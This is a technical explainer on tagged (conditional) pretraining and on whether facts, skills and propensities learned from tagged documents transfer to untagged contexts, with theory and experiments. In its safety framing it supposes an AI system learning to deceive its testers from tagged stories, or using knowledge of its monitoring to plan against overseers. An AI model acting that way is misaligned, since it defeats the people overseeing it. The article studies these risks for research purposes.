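# Why weight sharing lets knowledge from tagged documents transfer into untagged contexts

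## Tagged training and the question of what crosses the tag

A large language model is a program that predicts how text continues. It gets its abilities from the documents its developers train it on. Some of those documents contain material the developers do not want the finished model to use, such as insults, instructions for making weapons, and fiction about AI systems that deceive people. Developers commonly filter out these documents before training. With tagging, they instead keep the documents, add a tag to each one (a special token or short string that marks its source or kind), and later run the model without that tag.

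Weight sharing means that a model processes every input with the same set of numbers, its weights, whatever the input's tag. If the model instead stored what it learned under each tag separately, tagging documents would affect untagged inputs no more than filtering those documents out would. Because the weights are shared, the changes that tagged documents make to them remain when the tag is missing. Those changes may have no effect on untagged inputs, since the model may also have learned to use them only when the tag is present. Cross-tag transfer occurs when the model uses, in an untagged input, something it learned only from tagged documents.

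### Learning by next-token prediction

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random.

Training compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ and parameters θ, the total is

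L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ).

The gradient of this loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of text. It doesn't store documents separately or record which document changed which parameter. Any fact the model retains is stored as small changes to many parameters, and other documents have changed those same parameters.

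### How a tag reaches the words after it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each token position and updates it at every layer. The main model in *Mark, Don't Erase* by Lee, Han and Yun (2026) has 48 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. Before the first layer, each state depends only on its token. After the last layer, the state at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

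Each layer does two things. The attention step lets a position take in information from itself and from earlier positions. In simplified form, the state hᵢ at position i becomes

hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ, with j running from 1 to i.

The model computes the weights aᵢⱼ from the hidden states for each input, and they add up to one. The parameter matrix V is the same for every position and input. After attention, a small network transforms each state separately, also using the same parameters for every position and input.

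When a tag is at position 1, any later position that gives it some attention weight takes in part of its vector. After a few layers, every state in the document may differ from what it would have been without the tag. The influence runs only forward, so a tag in the middle of a document cannot affect the prediction of the words before it. The model processes the tag as one more word of input. This can change the states enough for the model to learn quite different behaviour with and without the tag, but the parameters, V and all the other matrices, are identical in both cases.

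*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates two roles that a token plays in training, as a target for the model to predict and as context for later predictions. The paper studies corrupted words, not document tags, but the distinction applies directly to tags. A developer can remove the loss on the tag so that the model isn't trained to write it, while every later prediction still uses it as context.

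### Conditional training and filtering

Conditional training is next-token prediction with the tag as part of the context. Writing c for the tag, the loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

the negative log-probability of the text given its tag. The model learns what kind of text goes with each tag, and whoever runs it later can choose the tag or leave it out.

Tagging methods differ in where they place the tag and whether the model learns to predict it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an automatic classifier to score each sentence (or line of code), then put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. Their formula, as written, includes the tags among the tokens the model learns to predict. When using the model, they started its output with the "good" token. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning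 Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain before its text and left the domain out of the loss. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token inside unsafe passages, at random positions that make up 5% of the sequence length. Lee and colleagues put theirs directly before individual hazardous sentences.

The last two recipes are closest to the relevant case because they tag only the unwanted text. A tag used this way is called a disallowed tag. An input with this tag is a tagged context, and an input without it is an untagged context.

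Filtering removes the unwanted text from the training data, so it contributes nothing to the loss. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist and dropped 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models then repeated a small part of the remaining data to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to harmless abilities for the same effect on unwanted ones. Some damage is hard to avoid because unwanted documents also contain ordinary information, and *Safety Pretraining* warns that training on safe data alone risks a significant loss of factual coverage. Filtering does have an advantage over tagging, because anyone who holds a tagged model's weights can supply the tag, whereas with a filtered model they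 would have to find the missing data and train on it.

### Why developers want opposite answers

*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a March 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout), raises the concern that training a model to predict text about AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Possible remedies include filtering out that text and conditional pretraining, which the commenter Daniel Tan lists among the methods to test. Another commenter, Raemon, argued for keeping the knowledge because one of the most valuable jobs for a slightly superhuman AI would be to align much stronger ones, and it is hard to see how it could do so without knowing how alignment fails. On this view, the ideal tag would confine the bad disposition to tagged contexts while letting the knowledge transfer to untagged ones.

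Other developers want a tag to confine information as well as behavior. They might want a model that can do mathematics or chemistry but knows nothing about humans, such as what they believe and fall for, or nothing about itself, such as how it is trained and monitored. Such a model would have less useful information if it ever planned against its overseers. Filtering the training data is difficult because people turn up in nearly every document on the web, and a strict filter would throw out much of the chemistry too. Tagging would keep the chemistry, but it does little for these developers if the model can still use most of the facts without the tag, even if it seems well-behaved there.

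Whether high cross-tag transfer is good or bad therefore depends on what the tag is for, and a result about behaviour may be of no use to someone who needs a result about knowledge.

### Propensities, facts and skills

At least three kinds of thing may transfer from tagged documents into untagged contexts: propensities, facts and skills. A propensity is a tendency to produce a certain kind of text or behaviour, such as insults, flattery or answers in German. A fact is a piece of information, such as the name of a company's founder. A skill is a procedure that works on new cases, such as finding the flaw in an unfamiliar program. Researchers can test for propensities by sampling the model's output, for facts by asking questions with known answers, and for skills by setting new problems.

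A model trained on a tagged collection of reports about how AI systems have deceived their testers could pick up an inclination to deceive, the knowledge that a particular test exists, and some skill at working out what a tester can see. Turner relies on the distinction between these effects when answering readers who objected that a clever AI would find out about deception anyway. Turner replied that this objection misses the point, because the fear is that training on "AI deceives" strengthens the machinery for deceiving, not that the AI learns deception exists.

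Much of the best-known evidence for tagging concerns what models tend to write. Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and graded them for offensiveness, personal data or sloppy code. Conditional training cut the offensiveness score by about a factor of ten. A model can score well on that test while every fact from the "bad" sentences remains available to it. The researchers' stated aim was to let the model learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

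Propensities also don't all transfer together. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, first trained a model on documents describing a special "quarantine" context in which AIs may misbehave. They then trained it, inside that context, on reckless advice written in a distinctive style such as German or Shakespearean prose. Outside the context, the recklessness fell but the style still appeared. Both traits are propensities, so this result isn't evidence about whether facts transfer. It does show that one tag on one set of documents can hold back one trait and let another through, so asking only whether the tag works is too coarse.

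### The transfer ratio

To put a number on transfer one needs two comparisons. The tagged score is the model's result on some test when the tag is present, and it shows how much there was to carry over. The filtered score comes from a second model that never trained on the tagged documents and is otherwise as similar as possible. The transfer ratio is

(untagged score − filtered score) / (tagged score − filtered score).

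In an invented example with four-option questions, the filtered model scores 25%, the same as guessing, while the tagged model scores 70% with its tag and 55% without it. The tagged documents therefore add 45 points with the tag and 30 without it, so the ratio is 30/45, or 0.67. A ratio of 0 means that the tagged model does no better without its tag than the filtered model, and a ratio of 1 means that it does as well without the tag as with it.

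The filtered score matters because a model learns a lot about a topic from text on other topics, and without the subtraction, all of that learning would count as transfer. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that chess models trained on no games containing a check ranked the legal replies to check nearly as well as ordinary chess models did.

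The ratio is mostly noise when the model learned little from the tagged documents, because the denominator is then small. With a filtered score of 60% and a tagged score of 64%, a two-point error in an untagged score of 62% can put the ratio anywhere from 0 to 1. The tagged score can also overstate what the model learned from the documents, because a tag hints at what sort of answer fits. Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of common-sense questions, and accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% although the address contained no answers. This kind of boost enlarges the denominator and makes transfer look lower than it is. A third model, trained on the same documents without tags, would help show how much of the gap comes from the hint.

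### What a low untagged score can hide

The model in Lee and colleagues' main experiment correctly answered 80.4% of a set of questions on hazardous biology when the serving software supplied the tag, and 10.1% when it did not. The second figure is a poor measure of knowledge because the researchers had trained the model to refuse such questions without the tag, and it refused 86.3% of them. These refusals explain why it scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also explain why the transfer ratio is −0.27 when 25% stands in for the score of a filtered model, which the study did not train. Of the few questions the model did answer without the tag, it got roughly three in four right. Those may have been the easier ones, but a model that lacked the knowledge would be unlikely to do so well.

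The case illustrates a measurement problem but provides little evidence about transfer. The original model scored 79.2% before any tagging, so the tag marked knowledge the model mostly already had. Lee and colleagues note that tagging from the start of pretraining, when a model first acquires its knowledge, has yet to be tested.

Refusal is easy to spot, but other causes of a low score look just like ignorance. A model whose training text always carried tags may do badly without one because plain text is unfamiliar. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on text with web addresses and tested it without them, it scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, against 42.7% for a model that had never seen the addresses. To remedy this, they dropped the addresses for the last tenth of training. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged for much the same reason. This should be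 less of a problem for a developer who tags only the unwanted documents, since most of the training text is untagged.

Prompt length also matters. Without a tag, a model has to infer the kind of document from the text alone. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), models trained with tags are worse at this inference, but less so when the prompt contains enough information to make the kind of document obvious. A one-line question may therefore fail to elicit knowledge that a page of relevant context would.

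Tests that measure loss instead of right answers have a similar problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers fitted a correction to the model's output scores before reporting losses, because the raw loss after removal can be misleadingly high. A model that assigns too little probability to certain words will have high loss on every text that contains them, regardless of what it knows about the subject.

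Even a genuine score near the floor is a poor guide to how much training would bring out a model's knowledge. Marosi and Antal took models that had never been trained on a particular skill, gave them the missing examples, and measured how much data each needed to reach a set level. Among 207 such runs that began near the floor, the starting score correctly predicted which of two runs would need more data only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. An estimate based on the model's progress on the rest of its training text was right 85% of the time. Their models lacked the data altogether and had no tags, but the same problem arises when a tagged model is tested without its tag and shows no knowledge. The obvious next steps are to restore the tag and test again, and to retrain the tagged and filtered models on the same few examples to see which recovers faster.

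## Theory: how an update on a tagged document changes untagged predictions

A document affects a model only through the training steps taken on it, so any transfer from tagged documents to untagged contexts must begin with individual steps. Basic calculus can predict almost exactly how one step on a tagged document changes the model's answer to an untagged question about the same subject. The effect of a whole training run is harder to predict because it depends on how the network represents the tag.

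### The effect of one step

Call the loss on the tagged example L_T and the loss on the untagged one L_U, with gradients g_T and g_U. A step of size η on the tagged example moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_T. When the step is small, the change in any loss is close to its gradient times the change in the parameters, which gives

L_U(θ − ηg_T) − L_U(θ) = −η g_U · g_T + a remainder of order η².

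The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, with one entry per parameter, and adds up the results. Training on the tagged document improves the untagged prediction if the sum is positive and worsens it if the sum is negative.

In a model with two parameters, g_T might be (3, 1) and g_U might be (2, −1). Their inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the untagged loss by about 0.05. The same step lowers the tagged loss by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10, so the untagged loss falls about half as much.

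Because tagged and untagged inputs share weights, the inner product of their gradients is almost never exactly zero, though it can be tiny or negative. If they used separate parameters, each gradient would be zero wherever the other was not, so the inner product would always be zero. Gradient alignment is the degree to which the two gradients point in the same direction, and researchers can measure it directly in a real model.

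Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used a decomposition of this kind to study how training on one example changes a language model's other answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives it for log-probabilities, as −η times a product of three factors plus a remainder of order η². One factor is the error on the training example, which is close to zero if the model already predicted the right word. Another compares how the parameters influence the model's raw scores on the two inputs, here the tagged document and the untagged context. The third converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. The formula applies directly to the first token of an answer, but later tokens complicate it because each one also depends on the answer so far.

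This mathematics does not limit the effect to questions about the same subject. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B.

### When the two gradients agree

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices that multiply hidden states. Take one such matrix W, with input state h and output Wh, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for W is then the table of products of the entries of e with the entries of h. For a tagged and an untagged example, the inner product of two such tables simplifies to

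(e_U · e_T)(h_U · h_T).

A full network sums terms like this over its matrices and over pairs of token positions. A term is large when the hidden states are alike and the two examples need similar corrections. For a question about who founded a company, the corrections near the output should be similar, since both examples need a higher score for the same name. The hidden states may or may not be alike, because a tag can change them a great deal.

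A single matrix permits an exact account of many steps as well. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from the fact that gradient descent only ever adds such tables to the initial matrix W₀. After T steps, the layer's output on a new state h is

W₀h + Σₜ (hₜ · h) εₜ,

where hₜ is the layer's input at step t and εₜ is −η times the error gradient at that step. The layer therefore works as a memory of its training inputs, with each stored correction weighted by how closely its input resembles the present one. If an untagged state is at right angles to every tagged state, the layer contributes nothing it learned from the tagged documents. As Irie and colleagues put it, nothing is "forgotten", and only retrieval can fail. Later corrections can cancel earlier ones, however, and training also changes the layers below, so the state that a sentence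 produces at the end of training may differ from the one it produced when the model learned from it. Their experiments used small image classifiers and an older type of language model, not transformers.

This account leaves open how similar the states will be at the end of training. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), distinguishes "math-like" theories, which offer guarantees under strict assumptions, from "physics-like" ones, which approximate the behaviour of real systems. The one-step formula is most useful as a physics-like theory. A model small enough to solve helps show where a full training run could end.

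### A toy model in which the tag is one more feature

The following model is an invented illustration. Each fact s has its own feature u_s, a unit vector orthogonal to the features of all other facts. The tag adds λv, where v is a unit vector orthogonal to every u_s and λ is the strength of the tag. A tagged input is u_s + λv, and the same input without its tag is u_s. The output is w · x, where x is the input and w holds the weights. The model is trained on N tagged facts with numerical answers y_s, whose mean is m, and no untagged example mentions these facts.

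Infinitely many choices of w fit this data. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the shortest one, a standard result on which Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, also build their theory. The shortest w is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

w = Σ α_s (u_s + λv).

Because the features are at right angles, the untagged output for fact s is just α_s. The tag contributes the same amount to every tagged output, namely t = λ² Σ α_s. Fitting the data requires α_s + t = y_s for each fact. Adding these N equations and solving for t gives t = λ²Nm/(1 + λ²N), so the untagged output is

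y_s − t = (y_s − m) + m/(1 + λ²N).

With N = 100 and λ = 1, the mean answer shrinks to about 1% of its size when the tag is absent, while each fact's difference from the mean stays the same. If the answers average 10 and one of them is 12, that fact's untagged output is 2.1. Most of the mean is stored in the weight on v because raising that one weight raises the output for all 100 facts, whereas storing the mean under every u_s would take 100 separate increases.

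A language model scores candidate answers, and only the differences between scores matter, so an output of 2.1 in place of 12 is not necessarily a failure of memory. Suppose the formula is applied to each candidate, with a target score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. If the 100 facts are spread evenly over 20 answers, the tag contributes equally to all 20 scores, so removing it leaves the right answer ahead by exactly 1, the same lead as with the tag. If all 100 facts have the same answer, its lead without the tag falls to about 0.01. If 90 facts have one answer and 10 have another, the right answer's lead without the tag is 0.21 for facts with the common answer and 1.79 for facts with the rare one.

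A common tag can absorb what its documents share, but not what distinguishes them. For example, the tag's weight can absorb almost all of an insulting tone that runs through every tagged document, but not the names of 100 different founders. This would let one tag suppress a propensity while leaving facts available, as many developers hope. However, the tag can also absorb knowledge that every tagged document presupposes, such as the existence of a certain safety test.

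When N = 1 and λ = 1, the only fact is also the mean, and half of it carries over to untagged predictions. If a developer gave each document its own tag, the same would be true of every fact, so using many narrow tags could hide more than using a single broad one.

Some published results fit this picture. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) found that fine-tuning with a context before the text produced smaller gradients and changed the model less than ordinary fine-tuning on the same tokens, probably because the context removed the need to fit general statistics of the corpus. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied image tasks in which a context cue showed which of two features determined the answer. When the cue alone could predict two thirds of the training answers, the networks relied on this shortcut and scored worse than chance on unseen combinations of features. When the cue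 predicted 9/16 of the answers, they scored better than chance.

### Letting the tag gate the memory

The first toy model assumes that a tag adds the same vector to every input. It therefore excludes features that are active only when a particular fact and a particular tag occur together, which a transformer's nonlinear layers can also produce.

Give each fact a shared feature of strength a and a tag-specific feature of strength b, where strength means squared length. The tagged input is √a u_s + √b g_s and the untagged one is √a u_s, with g_s again at right angles to everything else. The shortest solution puts the coefficient y_s/(a + b) on each tagged input, which makes the untagged output

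a/(a + b) × y_s.

The number of facts no longer matters. If the shared and tag-specific features are equally strong, half of the answer transfers to the untagged context. If the tag-specific feature is nine times as strong, a tenth transfers. If a = 0, nothing transfers, even though the model fits the tagged documents perfectly and uses a single set of weights, so weight sharing makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it.

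Shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not change their order. Suppose that, with the tag, the right answer leads 19 equally likely wrong answers by 5 units of log-probability, which gives it a probability of 89%. At half that lead its probability is 39%, and at a tenth it is 8%, not far above the 5% expected from guessing. A test that takes the model's top answer would show complete transfer in all these cases, while a test that samples answers would show much less. In a real model even the top answer may change, because what the model learned from untagged documents also contributes to the scores.

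If the tag also adds its common vector, the two effects multiply, and the fact-specific part of the answer becomes a/(a + b) × (y_s − m). Real networks may lie anywhere between the two cases. The strengths presumably depend on how easily the model can recognise the tag (its extractability) and how much the tag helps to predict the content (its informativeness).

Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory is the closest published counterpart to this model. It covers kernel models, which keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them. Each input consists of components, which here could be a fact and a context. For a pair of components seen in training, the output is the sum of a value for each component and a value for the pair. For a new pair, the pair value is missing. The solution with the shortest weight vector spreads the answer over all available features, so part of the answer usually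 ends up in the pair value and is unavailable for new pairs. They call this effect "memorization leak".

One of their tasks was to add two numbers represented by symbols, after training on only some of the pairs. The theory predicts that sums for new pairs come out too small by the factor

pS/(1 + (p − 2)S).

S measures how strongly the features represent each component by itself, and equals 0.5 when they don't represent pairs at all. p is the number of symbols that training paired with every other symbol. With S = 0.4, the factor is 0.67 when p = 1 and 0.89 when p = 4. Three kinds of image network showed the predicted shrinkage when trained on pairs of pictures, so the effect isn't limited to kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave large language models to future work. They prove that in a very deep network of a common type with random weights, the features represent only complete combinations,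 so the model becomes a look-up table. This corresponds to a = 0 in the toy model. Training a network's features as well as its final weights could change this.

### How training could favour the shared route

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse networks that learn their features. Their network receives inputs from M domains, such as images rotated by different angles, and produces outputs in M domains, such as labels rearranged in different ways. It has to map every input domain to every output domain, but it is trained on only some of these pairs. The network could fit the training data with a separate pathway for each pair, or it could send all of them through one shared hidden layer.

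Both solutions reach zero training error, but the network learns the shared one faster because the shared layer gets a gradient from every route, while a private pathway gets one only from its own. By the time the private pathways begin to learn, the shared layer has removed most of the error they would have learned from. In a simulation with ten input and ten output domains, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes, and it then also handled the remaining routes. Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs found a similar threshold.

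Asking about a disallowed fact without the tag resembles using an untrained route, because the model learned the fact through tagged inputs but learned to answer untagged questions from other material. The mechanisms for reading a name and recalling something about it get gradients from all of the training text, which gives them an advantage during training over mechanisms that work only under the tag and get gradients only from tagged text.

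In the toy model, the untagged output also gets closer to the answer when a fact appears under more tags. If the fact appears under k different tags, each with its own feature of strength b, the untagged output is ka/(ka + b) of the answer. With a = b, this fraction rises from 50% for one tag to 80% for four.

Two features of the study by Saxe and colleagues limit how far it applies. They specified by hand which parts of the network were active for each route, while a language model has to learn this. The outcome also depended on the size of the initial weights. Networks that started with large random weights fitted their training routes just as well, but they formed no shared representation and failed on the untrained routes.

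### What the training loss leaves open

The training loss alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, because it only measures predictions on text in the training data. If no untagged document contains a question about who founded a certain company, a model that answers that question correctly without the tag can have exactly the same loss as one that answers with nonsense.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with an artificial language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" can't begin a valid string, so it has probability zero in training and the loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. They tested whether trained transformers would still match the numbers of a's and b's when continuing such prompts. An ordinary transformer did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20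 runs. They trained two other models with extra examples, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely in how often they matched the numbers. The 43.7% must therefore come from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

An untagged question in a large training corpus is probably rare rather than impossible. Suppose it appears once in ten million documents. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.99 then lowers the loss on that answer by 4.6, or less than 0.0000005 when averaged over all documents. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about learning from examples within a prompt. They show that a model can come arbitrarily close to the training distribution and still lack this ability.

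Limited capacity is one possible source of bias towards sharing. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats a well-trained model as an optimal learner with a fixed amount of storage, which it allocates wherever one more unit lowers the loss most. The paper compares this to filling a knapsack with the items that have the most value for their weight. On this account, a model may learn almost nothing from a collection of facts until the model is large enough or the collection makes up enough of the training mix.

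Applied to tags, this suggests that a model will rarely store two copies of a fact found in both tagged and untagged text, because the second would take up as much storage as the first and lower the loss very little. This is an inference from the paper's account, which concerns mixtures of data without tags. The argument supports the transfer of disallowed facts only indirectly. A fact found only in tagged documents needs just one copy anyway, so transfer depends on whether an untagged prompt can reach it. Restricting access to a whole collection could take little capacity, since one rule based on the tag might cover every fact in it. But if the model stores ordinary facts where both contexts can reach them, disallowed facts may end up in the same kind of storage. The pressure to share storage also weakens in a model with spare capacity, so measurements of how many bits each parameter can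 hold are relevant.

### Would a perfect conditional model reveal anything?

One objection is that any transfer must result from imperfect training. If every disallowed document carries the tag, untagged text contains nothing disallowed, so a model that had learned the distribution of untagged text perfectly would produce nothing disallowed without the tag.

For text that the model writes from an empty prompt, this is correct. A perfect conditional model would reproduce the mix of untagged documents, and if none of them contained insults, neither would its output. Questions are another matter, because the person asking chooses the prompt. The probability a perfect model should give to an answer is

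p(question and answer | no tag) / p(question | no tag).

If the question never occurs in untagged text, the conditional probability of any answer to it there is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Many conditional models are then perfect. Some give the disallowed answer and some don't, so requiring a model to be perfect doesn't determine whether it gives that answer.

The objection is stronger when the question occurs in untagged text. If ordinary web pages contain the question with no answer or a wrong one, a perfect model will also leave it unanswered or answer it wrongly. Developers can use this by adding untagged examples in which the question is refused, as Lee and colleagues did for hazardous biology. In that case, the model withholds the answer because of the added examples, and the absence of disallowed text alone would not have been enough.

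Tagging mistakes turn the objection into an argument for transfer. For example, if a million documents include 10,000 disallowed ones and a classifier fails to tag 2% of those, 200 disallowed documents go untagged. If a certain question appears in one in ten disallowed documents and one in 100,000 ordinary ones, about 20 of the untagged disallowed documents and about 10 ordinary documents contain it. A perfect model that meets the question without a tag should then conclude, with a probability of about two thirds, that it is reading a disallowed document, and continue accordingly. Better training would make this inference more accurate.

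A prompt can therefore partly substitute for a tag, which is consistent with the advantage that *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found for longer prompts. Prompts can similarly restore behaviour, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) warns that knowledge or propensities its method suppresses may still "leak" into the model.

### A theorem about factorised weights

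Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, prove which of many equally good solutions training selects in a very small transformer. Few such proofs exist for transformers. They study out-of-context learning, where a model uses information from its training documents that is not in the prompt. They did not study tags, but their task has a similar gap in its training data.

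The data consist of statements about people. Everyone who lives in the same city speaks the same language. For some people, the training set includes both the city and the language. For the rest, it includes only the city, and the test is to predict their language.

The model has a single attention layer, which computes hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ. The matrix V is usually the product of two trainable matrices, the value and output matrices. Huang and colleagues compared a factorised model, which trains these two matrices separately, with a combined model, which trains their product as one matrix. Given a large enough inner dimension, both models can compute the same functions, so any difference in what they learn must come from the training process.

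The main theorem assumes a simplified form of attention that always gives equal weight to the person and the relation ("lives in" or "speaks"). It also assumes groups of equal size, very small training steps, enough training to bring the loss below a threshold, and some regularity conditions. As training continues, the weights grow, and their direction approaches a solution to the problem of finding the smallest matrix for which every right answer in the training data beats every wrong one by a margin of at least 1. For the combined model, size is measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factorised model uses the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of the separate patterns that make it up.

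A matrix with four entries shows why this matters. Let the columns stand for two people and the rows for city and language. The training data fix three of the entries at 1, and the second person's language, x, is unknown:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², so the Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, which means the model has learned nothing about the second person's language. The nuclear norm is 2.24 at x = 0 but only 2 at x = 1, where both columns are the same, so a single pattern describes the whole matrix. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore fills in the missing entry to match the first person's pattern.

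The theorem generalises this. Let m_train be the number of people in each group for whom training states both city and language, and m_test the number for whom it states only the city. At the factorised solution, the right language beats every wrong answer by at least

min{√(m_train/m_test), 1}.

At the combined solution, the correct language's margin over the other languages is exactly 0. Huang and colleagues tested this with 80 people and 20 city–language pairs, stating both city and language for one person in each group of four. In this setup, the factorised model's guaranteed margin is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Both models fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised one inferred the missing languages.

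The proof has some gaps. It shows that the factorised model approaches points that meet the standard conditions for a solution, but the margin result is for the best solution. Earlier work proves that training reaches the best solution when there are two possible answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that this is also true with more than two. When they also train the attention weights, they prove only that the combined model still fails. They leave networks with several layers to future work.

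We can apply the theorem to tags by treating the two relations as a tagged and an untagged way of asking for the same fact. Facts that training presents in both ways then correspond to the people with both statements. Even a few such facts guarantee a positive margin for the rest, but without any, the guarantee disappears. This suggests that some overlap between tagged and untagged material would help transfer.

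A tag should be an easier case than the one in the theorem, since the right answer is the same word in both contexts. With fixed attention, the model's score for an answer is the sum of a term from the person and a term from the relation. A tag would add a third term that is the same for every person, and removing the tag would leave the person's term in place, as in the first toy model. This small network can't gate individual facts by their tag, so it gives no evidence about whether a deeper network would.

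The margin depends only on how many people have both statements, not on whether one fact really implies the other. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on made-up names. Some pairings were real, such as Paris with French, and others were arbitrary, such as professions with colours. The researchers ranked the right answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. The mean rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for real city–language pairs and mostly between 0.15 and 1.84 for arbitrary pairings, which the models learned from as few as four people per group. Some of the arbitrary links were weak, since a model that knew only which five candidates were colours and guessed among them would average 2. Three results, two from Qwen-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B, were no better than that.

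Spurious associations could transfer from tagged documents to untagged contexts in the same way as true ones. Suppose a tagged collection contains stories about many AI systems, and the systems that know about a certain safety test usually go on to deceive their testers. If the systems in every story were deceptive, the model could learn to predict deception from the tag alone. But here deception varies with knowledge of the test, which the tag doesn't indicate, so the model could learn to predict deception from that knowledge, even when the tag is absent.

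## Experiments with invented facts: when models separate knowledge by source

The theory doesn't specify how similar a network's internal states are for the same fact with and without its tag. Researchers can measure this similarity in small models that learn only invented facts. They choose which contexts each fact appears in, and because no other text mentions an invented person, a model trained without the documents about that person could only guess the facts. Most of these experiments use languages, writing styles or sentence forms instead of tags, so applying their results to tags requires further inference.

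### Facts in two artificial languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on statements about invented people in two artificial languages. Each person has a birth city, a birth year, a death city and a death year. Each language is a set of sentence templates, usually five for each kind of fact. A template is a string of random words with slots for the person and the answer. The two languages share no words except the names, cities and years. Most of the models had six layers and about 2 million parameters.

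The training text stated between 0% and 30% of the facts in both languages, with the share varied in steps of two percentage points. Each remaining fact appeared in only one language, with at least one of that language's templates left out. The in-language test measured recall with the left-out templates, and the cross-language test asked for each fact in the language in which it had never appeared. All the models scored above 99% on the in-language test, but their cross-language scores ranged from 40% to 100%.

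We can convert these scores into a transfer ratio by treating the language that stated the fact as the tagged context. Guessing among 100 cities, 20 birth years and 30 death years is right about 3% of the time, so the ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1. Even the models that separated their languages most transferred a good part of their knowledge between them. Some transfer also occurred when no fact appeared in both languages, where the theorem of Huang and colleagues does not guarantee it.

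### How the separation looks inside the models

To find out why some models transferred more than others, Blum and colleagues compared hidden states at the word just before the answer (the context state, which a later section takes up). They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Let X be the states for a fact in one language's templates and Y the states for the same fact in the other's. The unification score is the average over facts of

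sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X).

If sentences in the same language have an average similarity of 0.9 and sentences in different languages average 0.45, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that changing the language alters the state no more than changing the wording does, so the model has a unified representation of the fact. A low score indicates separate representations.

Across training runs, the score's correlation with cross-language accuracy was 0.97. Blum and colleagues also computed a version from gradients instead of hidden states, which measures the alignment that the one-step formula depends on. Its correlation was 0.94. They calculated both scores from facts that appeared in the training text in both languages, but the scores also predicted accuracy on facts that appeared in only one.

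These high correlations need some caution, because the share of facts stated in both languages also correlates closely with cross-language accuracy and may be a common cause of part of the relationship. The score is also meaningful only for a model that has learned its facts, since an untrained network scores about 1 too because it doesn't yet distinguish anything. Still, among 110 runs that differed in overlap, in the balance between the languages (up to 20 to 1) and in how many words templates shared, picking the run with the best score worked about as well as picking by a small cross-language test.

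Blum and colleagues followed two models through training, one with 30% of its facts in both languages and one with 8%. Early in training, around checkpoint 564, two unrelated facts in the same language had more similar states in the second model than one fact in two languages. The first model, which eventually reached 100% cross-language accuracy, did not go through this phase. The pattern recurred across dozens of models and was clearest in the lowest layers. Neither ten times as much training nor ten times as many facts removed the problem.

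### Making the language less useful or harder to recognise

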